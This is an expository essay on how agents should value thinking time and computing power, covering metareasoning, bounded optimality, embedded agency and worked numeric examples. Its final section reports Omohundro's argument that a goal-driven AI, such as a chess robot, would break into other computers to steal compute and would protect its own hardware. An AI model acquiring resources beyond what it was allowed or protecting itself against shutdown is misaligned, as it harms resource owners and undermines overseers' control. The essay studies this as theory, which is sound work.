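# The value of computing power to an agent that knows its own thinking takes time and hardware

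## Thinking as something that happens in the world

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a chess program or a robot. Every physical agent uses a brain, processors or some other hardware to choose, and the world keeps changing while it does. Decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose well, has mostly ignored this and assumed an agent that finds the best option instantly and without using any resources. This assumption hides some reasons for action, because an agent that knows its thinking takes time and hardware may have reason to think less, acquire better computers, or protect the ones it has. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied the time and computation that thinking takes since the late 1980s, partly to build better software and partly to predict how very capable machines would behave.

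Suppose a delivery robot has to carry medicine across a town with a river. It already knows a detour that takes 25 minutes. A route over the bridge would take 10, but the robot's planner needs 180 billion operations to work it out. The bridge closes in six minutes, and the drive to it takes four. A robot that performs one billion operations a second finishes planning after three minutes and would reach the bridge a minute too late. It takes the detour instead and delivers at minute 28, three minutes later than if it had not planned. A robot that computes twice as fast finishes planning in 90 seconds, reaches the bridge half a minute before it closes and delivers after eleven and a half minutes.

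Planning software used to avoid this problem by assumption. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* that standard methods for planning around schedules assume that planning happens offline and the clock starts only when the plan is ready. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* and give an example. An agent must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. The train leaves in six minutes, but the agent needs eight minutes of computing to finish the train plan. The taxi plan needs either four or eight minutes of computing, with equal probability, and even then there is a 50 percent chance that paying the driver takes too long. An agent that must finish a plan before it moves can only try the taxi, and it succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent that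 can act while it plans spends four minutes on the taxi plan. If that fails, it boards the train and continues computing there, with an 80 percent chance that the train stops at the right terminal. Its probability of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

### Goals, utility and compute

An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake. The robot's final goal is early delivery, and its utility function scores how well each outcome serves that goal, here as 100 minus the minutes until the medicine arrives. When an agent is unsure of the outcome, it compares actions by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot already has its bridge plan, but traffic leaves it only a 70 percent chance of reaching the bridge before it closes. Success has a utility of 90. Failure means going four minutes back and then taking the detour, 33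 minutes in all, for a utility of 67. The expected utility of trying is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 67 = 83.1, against 75 for the detour, so the robot should try. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the economists' argument for choosing this way: an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes act inconsistently, and designers of important systems will want to avoid that.

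Something has instrumental value to an agent if it matters only because it helps the agent achieve something else. A processor can have this kind of value to the robot by helping it deliver early.

Deliberation is the computation an agent performs to choose an action. Compute is the processors, memory and running time it uses to do so. These resources limit the agent in different ways, so treating compute as one quantity can mislead. Speed is the number of operations a second, and multiplying it by running time gives total operations. Memory is how much the machine can hold at once. If the slow robot runs for twelve hours, it performs about 43 trillion operations, 240 times as many as the bridge plan needs, but it still misses the bridge. To meet a deadline, a machine must be fast enough to finish in time. For a problem that can wait, such as designing a new bridge, a slow machine that runs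 for a month may do just as well as a fast one that runs for a day. Neither speed nor running time helps much if the map and the half-finished routes do not fit in memory, since the planner then has to discard partial results and compute them again. Running time also depends on things outside the processor, such as a charged battery and nobody switching the machine off.

### The agent outside its world

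Most formal theories of agents leave out the time and hardware that thinking takes. They use a Cartesian model, in which the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. The model is named after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the exchange between agent and environment as a cycle. In each cycle, the agent uses the whole history of past actions and observations to choose an action, and the environment takes in that action and returns a new observation. Part of the observation is a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Hutter models both sides as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor alter, and two shared tapes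 carry actions to the environment and observations back to the agent. The agent's thinking happens on its private tape, so nothing in the environment can interrupt, slow or damage it.

The cycle also assumes that the environment stands still until the agent has chosen. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe both this turn-based loop and a real-time one. In the turn-based loop, the program updates the game only after a language model has finished reasoning and picked an action. In the real-time loop, the game updates at a fixed interval, and an unfinished answer counts as doing nothing. The researchers trained a small model on turn-based versions of the arcade games Frogger and Snake. When it played real-time versions at the highest time pressure, it lost at least 97 percent of its reward.

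The purest Cartesian agent is AIXI, Hutter's proposal for an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and discards the programs that conflict with its history so far. It treats simpler environments as more probable by halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. For each action it could take next, AIXI calculates the total reward it can expect up to some horizon, averaged over the remaining programs with those weights and assuming it will keep choosing as well as it can. It takes the action with the highest total.

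The time AIXI takes to find the action does not affect that total. Hutter left computing time out on purpose, separating how quickly an agent learns, counted in cycles, from how long it computes within a cycle. He regarded this separation as one of the main insights behind the theory. In his code-breaking example, AIXI is given a public encryption key and a scrambled message. It needs very little further information to recover the text, because the key already determines the secret prime numbers. Any known ordinary computer would take an extremely long time to find those primes, but that time doesn't count in the model.

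No computer can run AIXI exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) presents AIXI as an answer to what one would do with infinite computation. It shows that by default AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses certain to settle eventually on AIXI's choice. An agent that accepts being slightly worse than optimal can be limit computable, given a suitable definition of future value. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps a cycle, and it needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps each cycle. For programs of 100 bits, 2^*l* exceeds 10^30. The designer fixes *t* in advance, the agent has no action that would raise it, and the environment still waits while the agent computes.

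### How many steps full rationality takes

Omohundro gives a simpler formula for rational action. At each of N time steps, the agent receives one of S possible sensations and responds with one of A possible actions. To choose perfectly, it must consider every possible sequence of future sensations and actions. A straightforward computation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, far too many to be practical.

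Even if the robot has only 10 possible sensations and 4 possible actions, looking 10 steps ahead takes 10 × 10^10 × 4^10, or about 10^17, computing steps. At a billion computing steps a second, that is a little over three years. Looking 20 steps ahead takes about 2 × 10^33 computing steps, or some 70 million billion years. Faster hardware helps little, because each extra step of foresight multiplies the work by roughly 40. A computer a thousand times faster lets the robot look fewer than two steps further.

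The count applies to the straightforward method, and many real problems allow much better ones. If it doesn't matter how the robot reached its present position, it can reuse results across histories, and the work then grows in proportion to N. But such shortcuts depend on the problem's structure, and Omohundro's conclusion that agents in most environments must approximate rational action seems hard to dispute. The quality of an approximating agent's choices depends on how much compute it has.

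Omohundro's formula is also Cartesian. In lecture slides, he lists "mind external to environment" among the assumptions behind his theorems about rational systems. He also notes that defining the model gets subtle when the system can sense and modify its own structure.

### The agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what is missing with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He wants the best result in the game, and he has no need to think about the brain he is using to get it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is one more event in that world. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like her differ from Alexei:

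- they have no well-defined channels for input and output;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of the same sort of parts as everything else.

An agent like Emmy is an embedded agent. Two of the four differences directly concern compute. Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she cannot store a complete model of it, and what she can work out depends on how much memory she has and how fast she runs. Because she is made of ordinary parts, her thinking takes time and matter in the world, and she or anyone else can speed those parts up, add to them or break them.

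*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this picture. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so a pattern could in principle be an agent. Such an agent occupies a finite patch of cells, and its thinking follows the same rule as the rest of the grid. The paper proves that the size of the agent's internal state always limits it, however large the patch. In the usual Cartesian set-up, by contrast, a designer can always scale the agent up until it outgrows its environment.

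Nobody has a complete theory of embedded agents. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes, can modify, and holds to its own limits of time and space. In the extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reply that a model with so few assumptions may not be a useful theory of intelligence. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, objects that the measure relies on a super-intelligent designer who selects the agent from outside, so it still depends on an outside view. These are serious gaps in a full account of Emmy. But the reasons that concern compute require only a clock that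 keeps running while the agent thinks and a machine that the agent's actions can affect.

### Three reasons an idealised reasoner lacks

One reason for an agent to account for its own thinking time is to stop thinking early. The slow robot scores 72 if it plans and 75 if it leaves at once, so it does better to skip the planning. In less clear-cut cases, the agent has to weigh the improvement it expects from a little more thought against the loss from the extra delay. AIXI never has to weigh the two, because it loses nothing by delaying.

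Another reason is to get more compute. Doubling the robot's speed raises its best score from 75 to 88.5, so a faster processor is worth up to 13.5 minutes of delivery time to a robot whose only goal is making deliveries. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues more generally that most goals take physical and computational resources, so very different agents will tend to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued along the same lines. If the bridge had been closed all day, though, a faster processor would have been worth nothing to the robot. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) similarly argues that the value of resources to an agent that can do only a limited amount of work depends on what they help it achieve later and on the work of getting and keeping them.

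The last reason is to protect the compute the agent already has. Suppose the faster robot owes its speed to a second processor, and rain ruins that processor before the robot starts to plan. It is back to 75. If the rain ruins both processors, the medicine does not arrive. Hutter made this point about robots, though only in remarks outside his formal model. He observed that a robot that earns less reward when its hardware malfunctions will try to maintain itself, but that a flat battery can shut it down before it learns that batteries need charging, so its builders have to give it some of that knowledge from the start.

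## When to stop thinking

The slow delivery robot could only finish its bridge plan or skip it. Most thinking comes in smaller pieces, and an agent can stop after any of them, so it needs a way to tell when another piece is no longer worth the time. The usual approach is to treat a computation as an action. Driving uses time and changes where the robot is, while computing uses time and may change what the robot does next. The agent can therefore compare the expected utility of computing with that of acting, just as it compares two roads.

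### Better answers against delay

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, dating from 1987) applies this idea to a patient in intensive care with breathing trouble. Because the treatment is costly, a computer has to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The estimate becomes more precise the longer the computer works, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises to a peak and then declines, and the computer should stop at the peak, even though more computing would still improve the estimate.

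To calculate when to stop thinking, an agent needs a curve that gives the expected quality of its decision for each amount of computation. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) calls this curve a performance profile. The agent also needs to know how much utility it loses for each second it delays acting.

As a running example with invented numbers, suppose a decision is worth 100(1 − exp(−st/10)) units of utility after t seconds of thought at speed s, measured in billions of operations a second. Each second of delay subtracts 2 units. At speed 1, the first ten seconds of thought add about 63 units to the decision's worth, the next ten add 23, and the ten after that add only 9.

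The gain from a little more thought is the slope of this curve, 10 exp(−t/10) units a second. The agent should keep thinking until the slope falls to 2, which happens when exp(−t/10) = 0.2, or t = 10 × ln 5 ≈ 16.1 seconds. By then the decision is worth 80 units and the delay has subtracted 32.2, leaving a net 47.8.

| Seconds of thought | Worth of the decision | Cost of the delay | Net | Gain per further second |
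|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| 16.1 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 99.3 | 100.0 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

An agent that thinks for 50 seconds makes an almost perfect decision but ends up slightly worse off than if it had not thought at all.

If delay loses the agent 4 units a second, it should stop thinking after 9.2 seconds, for a net gain of 23.3 units. If delay loses it more than 10 units a second, it should act at once, because thinking gains only 10 units a second even at the start.

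The best method of thinking also depends on how much is lost with each second of delay. Suppose the agent has a cruder method that improves quickly but levels off at 50, with an answer worth 50(1 − exp(−t/2)) after t seconds. When each second of delay loses 2, the crude method nets at most 35.9, so the agent should use the thorough one. When each second loses 4, the crude method nets 27.3 after 3.7 seconds and beats the thorough method's 23.3. Horvitz found the same reversal with curves he sketched for the patient. As the patient's condition becomes more urgent, the computer should switch from a slow, accurate method to a faster one. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, the computer should follow a stored rule that needs almost no computing.

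Stopping when the slope, the rate at which thinking improves the plan, equals the rate of loss from delay works only if returns diminish. The robot's bridge plan is worth nothing until it is complete, so its slope is zero for the whole three minutes, and an agent that looked only at the slope would never start planning. For such a plan, the agent has to compare the value of the finished plan, minus the loss from the whole delay, with the value of acting immediately.

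### Dividing time between several problems

Dean and Boddy wanted a robot to handle several problems at once. Their robot stands beside a conveyor belt, and a partition hides part of the belt. Someone behind the partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but several objects may be in view together.

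A program that gives no answer until it has finished is badly suited to this job. Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which can pause and resume with almost no overhead, return some answer whenever they stop, and give better answers the longer they run. The robot then has to decide which object to think about in each slice of time.

Their method works backwards from the last deadline. Suppose two objects are in view, one 10 seconds from the end of the belt and the other 12, and that each has the performance profile of the running example. Only the later object remains in the last two seconds, so it gets all of that time. Each slice of the first ten seconds goes to the object whose curve is steeper at the total time it has been given so far, including those last two seconds. The earlier object gets six of the ten seconds and the later one gets four, so each gets six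 in total. Together the two decisions are worth 90.2, compared with 81.3 if the robot spent the first ten seconds on the earlier object alone.

When the robot can divide its time, the best division makes the curves equally steep, since otherwise it could gain by moving a second from one problem to another. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, calls this the resource balance principle and also applies it to memory, which a program should divide between its parts so that a little more would be equally useful to each. He argues that the same holds for the choice of processors in a machine.

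Dean and Boddy also considered cases in which thinking shortens the action. If all that matters is finishing early, the agent should stop thinking when another second of thought would save less than a second of action. The slow robot's three minutes of planning would save 15 minutes of driving, so it would be worthwhile if the bridge stayed open. In other cases, waiting gives the agent better information. A robot that photographs an object late gets a more accurate picture of where it will be, but has less time to analyse it.

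Their results rest on strong assumptions. The robot's responses must not depend on one another, and the robot must know the performance profiles. Working out the schedule must also take negligible time, which is reasonable for a few objects on a belt but harder to defend for many.

### The value of one more computation

A performance profile describes what thinking achieves on average, but an agent partway through a problem usually knows more than that. It may know that one option is clearly ahead, in which case more thought is probably wasted, or that two are nearly tied. The value of computation depends on this knowledge. It is the expected improvement in the chosen action from one more computation, minus the loss from the time and hardware that computation uses.

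Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Russell and Wefald derived a formula for the value of further computation in game-playing programs in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Later researchers usually credit the general theory to their *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

The difficulty is that the agent has to value a computation before it knows the result. Let α be the estimated value of the best option so far. The agent is considering a computation that will revise its estimate for some other option to a new value x. It doesn't know x, but it can have a probability distribution p(x) for it. If x turns out to be below α, the agent does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. If x is above α, the agent switches and gains x − α. The expected benefit is therefore

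E = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x greater than α.

A computation about the option that currently looks best helps if it lowers that option's estimate below the runner-up's, because the agent then avoids a mistake.

Suppose the delivery robot could also take a ferry, and it estimates the utility of the ferry route at 70 and the detour at 75. Working out the ferry's timetable would raise the ferry estimate to 90 with probability 0.2 and lower it to 65 with probability 0.8. The expected benefit is 0.2 × (90 − 75) = 3. If the calculation takes two minutes, the delay reduces utility by 2, so the net value is 1 and the robot should do the calculation. If it takes four minutes, the net value is −1 and the robot should not. If the new estimate could only fall between 66 and 74, the calculation would be useless however accurate it was, because the robot would take the detour either way.

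The expected benefit of a computation is never negative, for much the same reason as in the statistician I. J. Good's theorem on free information. A computation is therefore a bad idea only when the time and hardware it uses are worth more than that benefit.

Russell and Wefald's Othello program, MGSS\*, gets its probabilities from statistics on how much its estimates changed in earlier play when it looked further ahead. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell 2013, dating from 1990) describes an improved version that keeps performing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none has a positive value, then makes the move that looks best.

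Russell tested the improved program against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. Both used the same function to evaluate positions. Against a search six moves deep, the improved program won six games out of eight and examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Against a search two moves deep, each side won eight games, and the improved program examined about a fifth as many positions. Russell called the results preliminary, and eight games are too few to establish which program plays better. The position counts also leave out the time the program spends choosing which position to examine next. However, because it examined about 60 times fewer positions than the six-move search, it could spend much longer on each one and still take less time overall.

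#### Valuing computations one at a time

The formula is practical only because it simplifies. The website CogSci Summaries describes two of the simplifications in its notes on Russell and Wefald's 1991 book. The agent compares individual computations, never sequences of them. It also values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards, which Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption.

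That assumption can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the ferry route needs two connections, each of which works with probability one half. The route is worth 93 if both work and 55 otherwise. Checking a connection takes a minute. If the robot checks one and finds that it works, its estimate for the route rises to 74, still below the detour's 75. A single check therefore seems to have no benefit, and the robot leaves by the detour. But if it checks the second connection whenever the first works, it has a one-quarter chance of finding that the ferry route is worth 18 more than the detour. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, for an expected 1.5 minutes of checking. Subtracting 1 for each minute leaves a net gain of 3, which the robot gives up.

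Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", even though their Othello program did well with it. Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, note that the true value of a computation lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate. The lower one is its value if the agent had to act straight afterwards, and the upper one is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain from learning everything relevant without having to compute it. For the first check in the ferry example, these are 0 and 4.5. The true value is 4, not counting the resources the check itself uses, because half the time the robot will also have to spend resources on the second check. Their program learns from experience to approximate the true value.

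### When other work is waiting

So far, the harm from delay has come from outside the agent, as when a patient gets worse or a customer waits. But even when nothing gets worse, an agent with plenty of other things to do loses by thinking longer, because it cannot spend that time on another task. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost.

Suppose the agent of the running example has an endless queue of such tasks. Each takes 5 seconds to carry out after the agent has decided, and delay costs nothing in itself. If the agent thinks for t seconds about each task, it earns 100(1 − exp(−t/10)) units every t + 5 seconds. It wants the highest average rate:

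R(t) = 100(1 − exp(−t/10)) / (t + 5).

Another second of thought raises this average if it adds more than the average, and lowers it if it adds less. At the best t, the value added by another second equals the average, so 10 exp(−t/10) = R(t), which gives t = 8.6 seconds. Each decision is then worth 57.6 units, each task takes 13.6 seconds, and the agent earns 4.24 units a second.

At that rate, each extra second spent on the current task loses the agent 4.24 units in the long run, because it delays every later task by a second. An agent with only one task would also stop after 8.6 seconds if it lost 4.24 units for each second of delay. Thinking for 16.1 seconds, which was right when each second of delay lost the agent 2 units, would earn it only 3.8 units a second here.

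How much the agent loses by thinking for another second depends on what else it could be doing. If each task takes 20 seconds to carry out, the agent should think for 15 seconds and earns 2.2 a second, because fewer tasks fit into the same time and it loses less by delaying them. If only one task is in the queue and nothing else needs the machine, the agent loses nothing by thinking longer and can think for as long as it likes.

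In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian ran a simulation in which waiting work plays the same part. A machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. It can use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate, with the same kind of diminishing returns as in the running example. Letters arrive at random, and the machine has to finish with each one by the time the next arrives. It makes more mistakes or rejects more letters when they come quickly, and sorts few when they come slowly. Its utility per second was highest at about six letters a minute.

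### Thinking about how long to think

To stop thinking at the right moment, an agent has to estimate what more thought would add, and making that estimate also takes thought. Perhaps the agent should first decide how carefully to estimate, and before that how long to spend deciding, and so on, with no obvious place to begin.

Omohundro answers that the series "bottoms out". At some point, acting has higher expected utility than thinking about the action, and an agent that maximises expected utility then acts. The running example somewhat supports this, because the stakes shrink at each level. An agent that would otherwise think for 20 seconds would gain only 1.3 units by stopping at the best time instead. Finding that time is therefore worth at most 1.3 units, which is the loss from two thirds of a second of delay. Deciding how to use that two thirds of a second is worth even less.

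There is a best point to stop, but to find it the agent has to compare the expected utility of acting now with that of thinking longer, and the comparison itself takes time. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the right computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Lieder and colleagues describe choosing them optimally as computationally intractable, meaning that the work becomes infeasible on all but small problems. Horvitz accepted in a footnote that designers would have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit metareasoning, since otherwise the analysis would never end.

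Metareasoning can still be worth the time it takes when tasks differ. Suppose that half the tasks in the running example have a cost of delay of 2 and half have a cost of 8, and that the agent must check to tell them apart. If it never checks, its best policy is to think for 6.9 seconds every time, for an average net of 15.3. If it could tell instantly, it would think for 16.1 seconds about the less urgent tasks and 2.2 about the urgent ones, and average 25.0. Knowing the type of task therefore adds 9.6 units, and each second of checking loses 5 units on average, so the agent should check if it can do so in less than 1.9 seconds. If all the tasks had a cost of delay of 2, always thinking for 16 seconds would be as good as any amount of checking.

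Someone can do this calculation once, in advance, and build the better habit into the agent, which then doesn't need to repeat the calculation for every task.

### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian begin with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best action at every instant. Real agents cannot achieve this outside trivial environments. Much of artificial intelligence therefore aimed at programs that eventually find what would have been the best action when they started. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Good suggested maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and computation that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian object that if an agent does this separately for each decision, it has to find the best series of computations for that decision, which may itself take an enormous amount of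 computation.

Their alternative, bounded optimality, evaluates programs rather than individual actions or computations. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and range of environments if no other program the machine can run achieves higher average utility. If a program spends time deciding how long to think, its average utility already includes the loss from that delay, so there is no further level of reasoning to account for.

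For an ordinary computer, at least one program always has the best expected results, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. Nobody knows which program is best for it.

To prove more than that, they consider a simple kind of machine. It has a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, and a program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine takes the action that the best completed procedure recommends. They find the best program for each of three kinds of time pressure:

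- With a known deadline, it is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.
- With a fixed cost for each second, it is the single procedure with the highest quality minus time cost.
- With an unknown deadline, it may be a list that starts with quick procedures and moves on to slower, better ones, so that the machine always has something to fall back on.

The rule for a fixed cost agrees with the running example. If the agent had a procedure for every possible thinking time, the best one would take 16.1 seconds.

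Russell and Subramanian illustrate an unknown deadline with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure has the highest quality but has a 30 percent chance of finishing before the deadline, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which no other sequence beats. In the mail-sorting simulation, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network at six letters a minute, on the same hardware.

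They also ask how much an agent loses if its designer doesn't know the time pressure in advance. They build a universal program that runs the best procedure for a very short deadline, then the best one for a deadline twice as long, and keeps doubling. If a specialised program would finish in t seconds, the universal program reaches an equally good procedure in a round with a deadline of less than 2t, and all the rounds through that one take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, it will therefore have an answer at least as good by time t. To know when to stop, it still needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target quality at which to act.

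Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent, but somebody still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian do not count the computation this search takes, and the search can be hard even for their simple machine. They cite a result by John Binder that, for unrestricted deadline probabilities, any method needs exponentially many look-ups of those probabilities in the worst case. This hardly matters for a mail sorter, because an engineer can spend a week on a program that will sort letters for years. But an agent that rewrites its own program must search with the same time and processors it uses for its work. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that a learning agent may never settle into a stable best program. It may have to plan over a shorter horizon and keep rewriting itself. I think bounded optimality defines the right standard for such an agent but does not give it a method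 for meeting that standard.

### Planning against a running clock

When planners work on real schedules, their possible plans expire at different times, and they usually don't know how much more computing each plan needs. Planning research by Coles and colleagues and by Elboher and colleagues starts from this situation.

A planner in this position has to consider urgency as well as expected progress per minute. Suppose one plan needs 8 more minutes of computing, will work with probability 0.6 and expires in 10 minutes. Another needs 10 minutes, will work with probability 0.9 and expires in 20. The second offers more probability of success per minute of computing, but if the planner starts with it, the first plan expires and the chance of success is 0.9. If the planner starts with the first, it finishes both in 18 minutes, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96. Dean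 and Boddy's robot also takes urgency into account, by working backwards from its last deadline.

The agent can also gain by thinking while it acts. In the queue of tasks, it thought for 8.6 seconds and then spent 5 seconds acting on its decision. If it can plan the next task while it carries out the current one, it should think for only those 5 seconds. Each decision is then worth only 39.3 units, but the agent completes a task every 5 seconds and earns 7.9 units a second instead of 4.24.

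Planning while acting can also let an agent meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. The slow delivery robot would have missed the bridge by a minute because it planned for three minutes before setting off. Suppose the road to the bridge and the detour are the same for the first two minutes. The robot can set off at once and plan as it drives. It reaches the fork after two minutes, waits there one minute for the plan, and gets to the bridge at minute five, a minute before it closes. It delivers the medicine at minute 11 and scores 89 instead of 75, with the same processor.

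At the fork, the robot has to decide whether to wait or commit to a road before it has finished planning. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* studies this choice. Most programs that search for a path while moving follow a fixed rule. One well-known program always commits to a single step and then searches again, while others always follow their best path as far as they have searched. The paper explores whether a program does better by deciding, as it plans, how many steps to commit to and whether to stay where it is and keep searching. Committing to more steps gives the robot more time to think before its next choice, but leaves it less free to change course.

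## What a faster or larger computer is worth

An agent that chooses well when to stop thinking makes the best use of the computer it has, but it might do better with a faster or larger one. Steve Omohundro, who founded a company to develop self-improving software, has argued since 2007 that almost any capable agent would realize this and act on it.

### The chess robot

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short conference talk, he warns that such a robot will break into other computers and steal resources unless its builders design it very carefully. The builders did not give the robot an interest in computers, so Omohundro has to explain where that interest comes from.

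Everything an agent does uses some mix of space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and computing uses all four. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, therefore describes rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". He argues that an agent with more resources can do better at almost any goal. A chess-playing robot with twice the processing power can examine more positions before each move, and it should win more games. The robot takes whichever action most raises its expected number of wins. If that means running its program on a neighbour's computer, it will do so, because its goal gives no weight to the neighbour's loss.

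*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies drives and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is the efficiency drive, the tendency to get more out of the resources an agent already has, for instance by finding a better search algorithm. Another is the acquisition drive, the tendency to get more resources. An agent that ignores a drive gives up some utility.

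Both drives give an agent reason to act early. An agent spends resources on a better algorithm once and benefits from it for as long as it operates, so Omohundro expects agents to improve themselves quickly. An agent that acquires a processor early can use it for longer and prevents rivals from acquiring it.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) says that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would help it play better. This is hard to deny, but it leaves out how much better the agent would play and what the resources would cost. A robot that already wins nearly every game has little reason to buy or steal another processor.

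### Utility against resources

In his lecture slides, Omohundro plots the utility an agent can achieve against its computational resources, assuming that an ideal designer chooses the best program for each size of machine. This is close to what Russell and Subramanian call a bounded-optimal program, but with the size of the machine allowed to vary.

At the left end of the graph, the agent has almost no compute and can only repeat one action. That is enough in some environments, such as a line with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right, where the agent should always move left. With a little more compute, the agent can react to what it senses, as a bacterium does. With more, it can learn, for example by trying two levers with unknown payoffs for a while and then settling on the better one. Further along, it can build models of its environment and deliberate, then reason about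 its own reasoning, and then redesign itself. At the right end, it can fully calculate the best action, so more compute adds no value and the curve is flat.

The curve never falls, because an agent can leave spare compute idle. Omohundro expects it usually to be concave, with each addition to the machine worth less than the one before. The first additions let an agent grasp the main structure of its environment, while later ones add only fine detail.

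Compute also has a price, which can be expressed in units of utility and drawn as a rising line on the same graph. The best machine is the one where the curve is furthest above the line. At that point the slope of the curve equals the marginal cost of compute, the price of one more unit. In a simple environment the curve flattens early, so a small machine is best. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects thrive alongside mammals, since in a simple enough niche a larger brain would take more resources than it was worth.

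### The running example at different speeds

The running example can give this curve actual numbers. At speed s, thought adds 10s × exp(−st/10) units a second after t seconds, and the agent should again stop when this falls to the 2 units that each second of delay loses. That gives exp(−st/10) = 1/(5s), so the best thinking time is

t = (10/s) ln 5s.

By then the decision is worth 100 − 20/s, and the delay has lost the agent (20/s) ln 5s. The best net value at speed s is therefore

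100 − (20/s)(1 + ln 5s).

This formula holds for speeds of at least 0.2.

| Speed (billion operations a second) | Seconds of thought | Billion operations | Worth of the decision | Cost of the delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 23.0 | 90.0 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 95.0 | 15.0 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 36.9 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 88.3 |
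| 16 | 2.7 | 43.8 | 98.8 | 5.5 | 93.3 |

A faster agent performs more operations in less time, so it makes a better decision sooner. When speed doubles from 1 to 2, the agent gains 19.2 units, of which 10 come from the better decision and 9.2 from the shorter delay. When speed doubles from 8 to 16, it gains only 5 units, three quarters of them from the shorter delay, because the decision was already almost perfect.

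An agent can estimate the value of a small increase in speed without knowing the whole curve. If its processor becomes 1 percent faster, it can do the same computation in 1 percent less time and lose 1 percent less to delay. It could also think a little more, but this adds almost nothing, because at the best stopping point the gain from extra thought only just matches the loss from extra delay. A 1 percent gain in speed is therefore worth 1 percent of what the agent currently loses to delay. That is 0.32 units a decision at speed 1 and 0.09 at speed 8.

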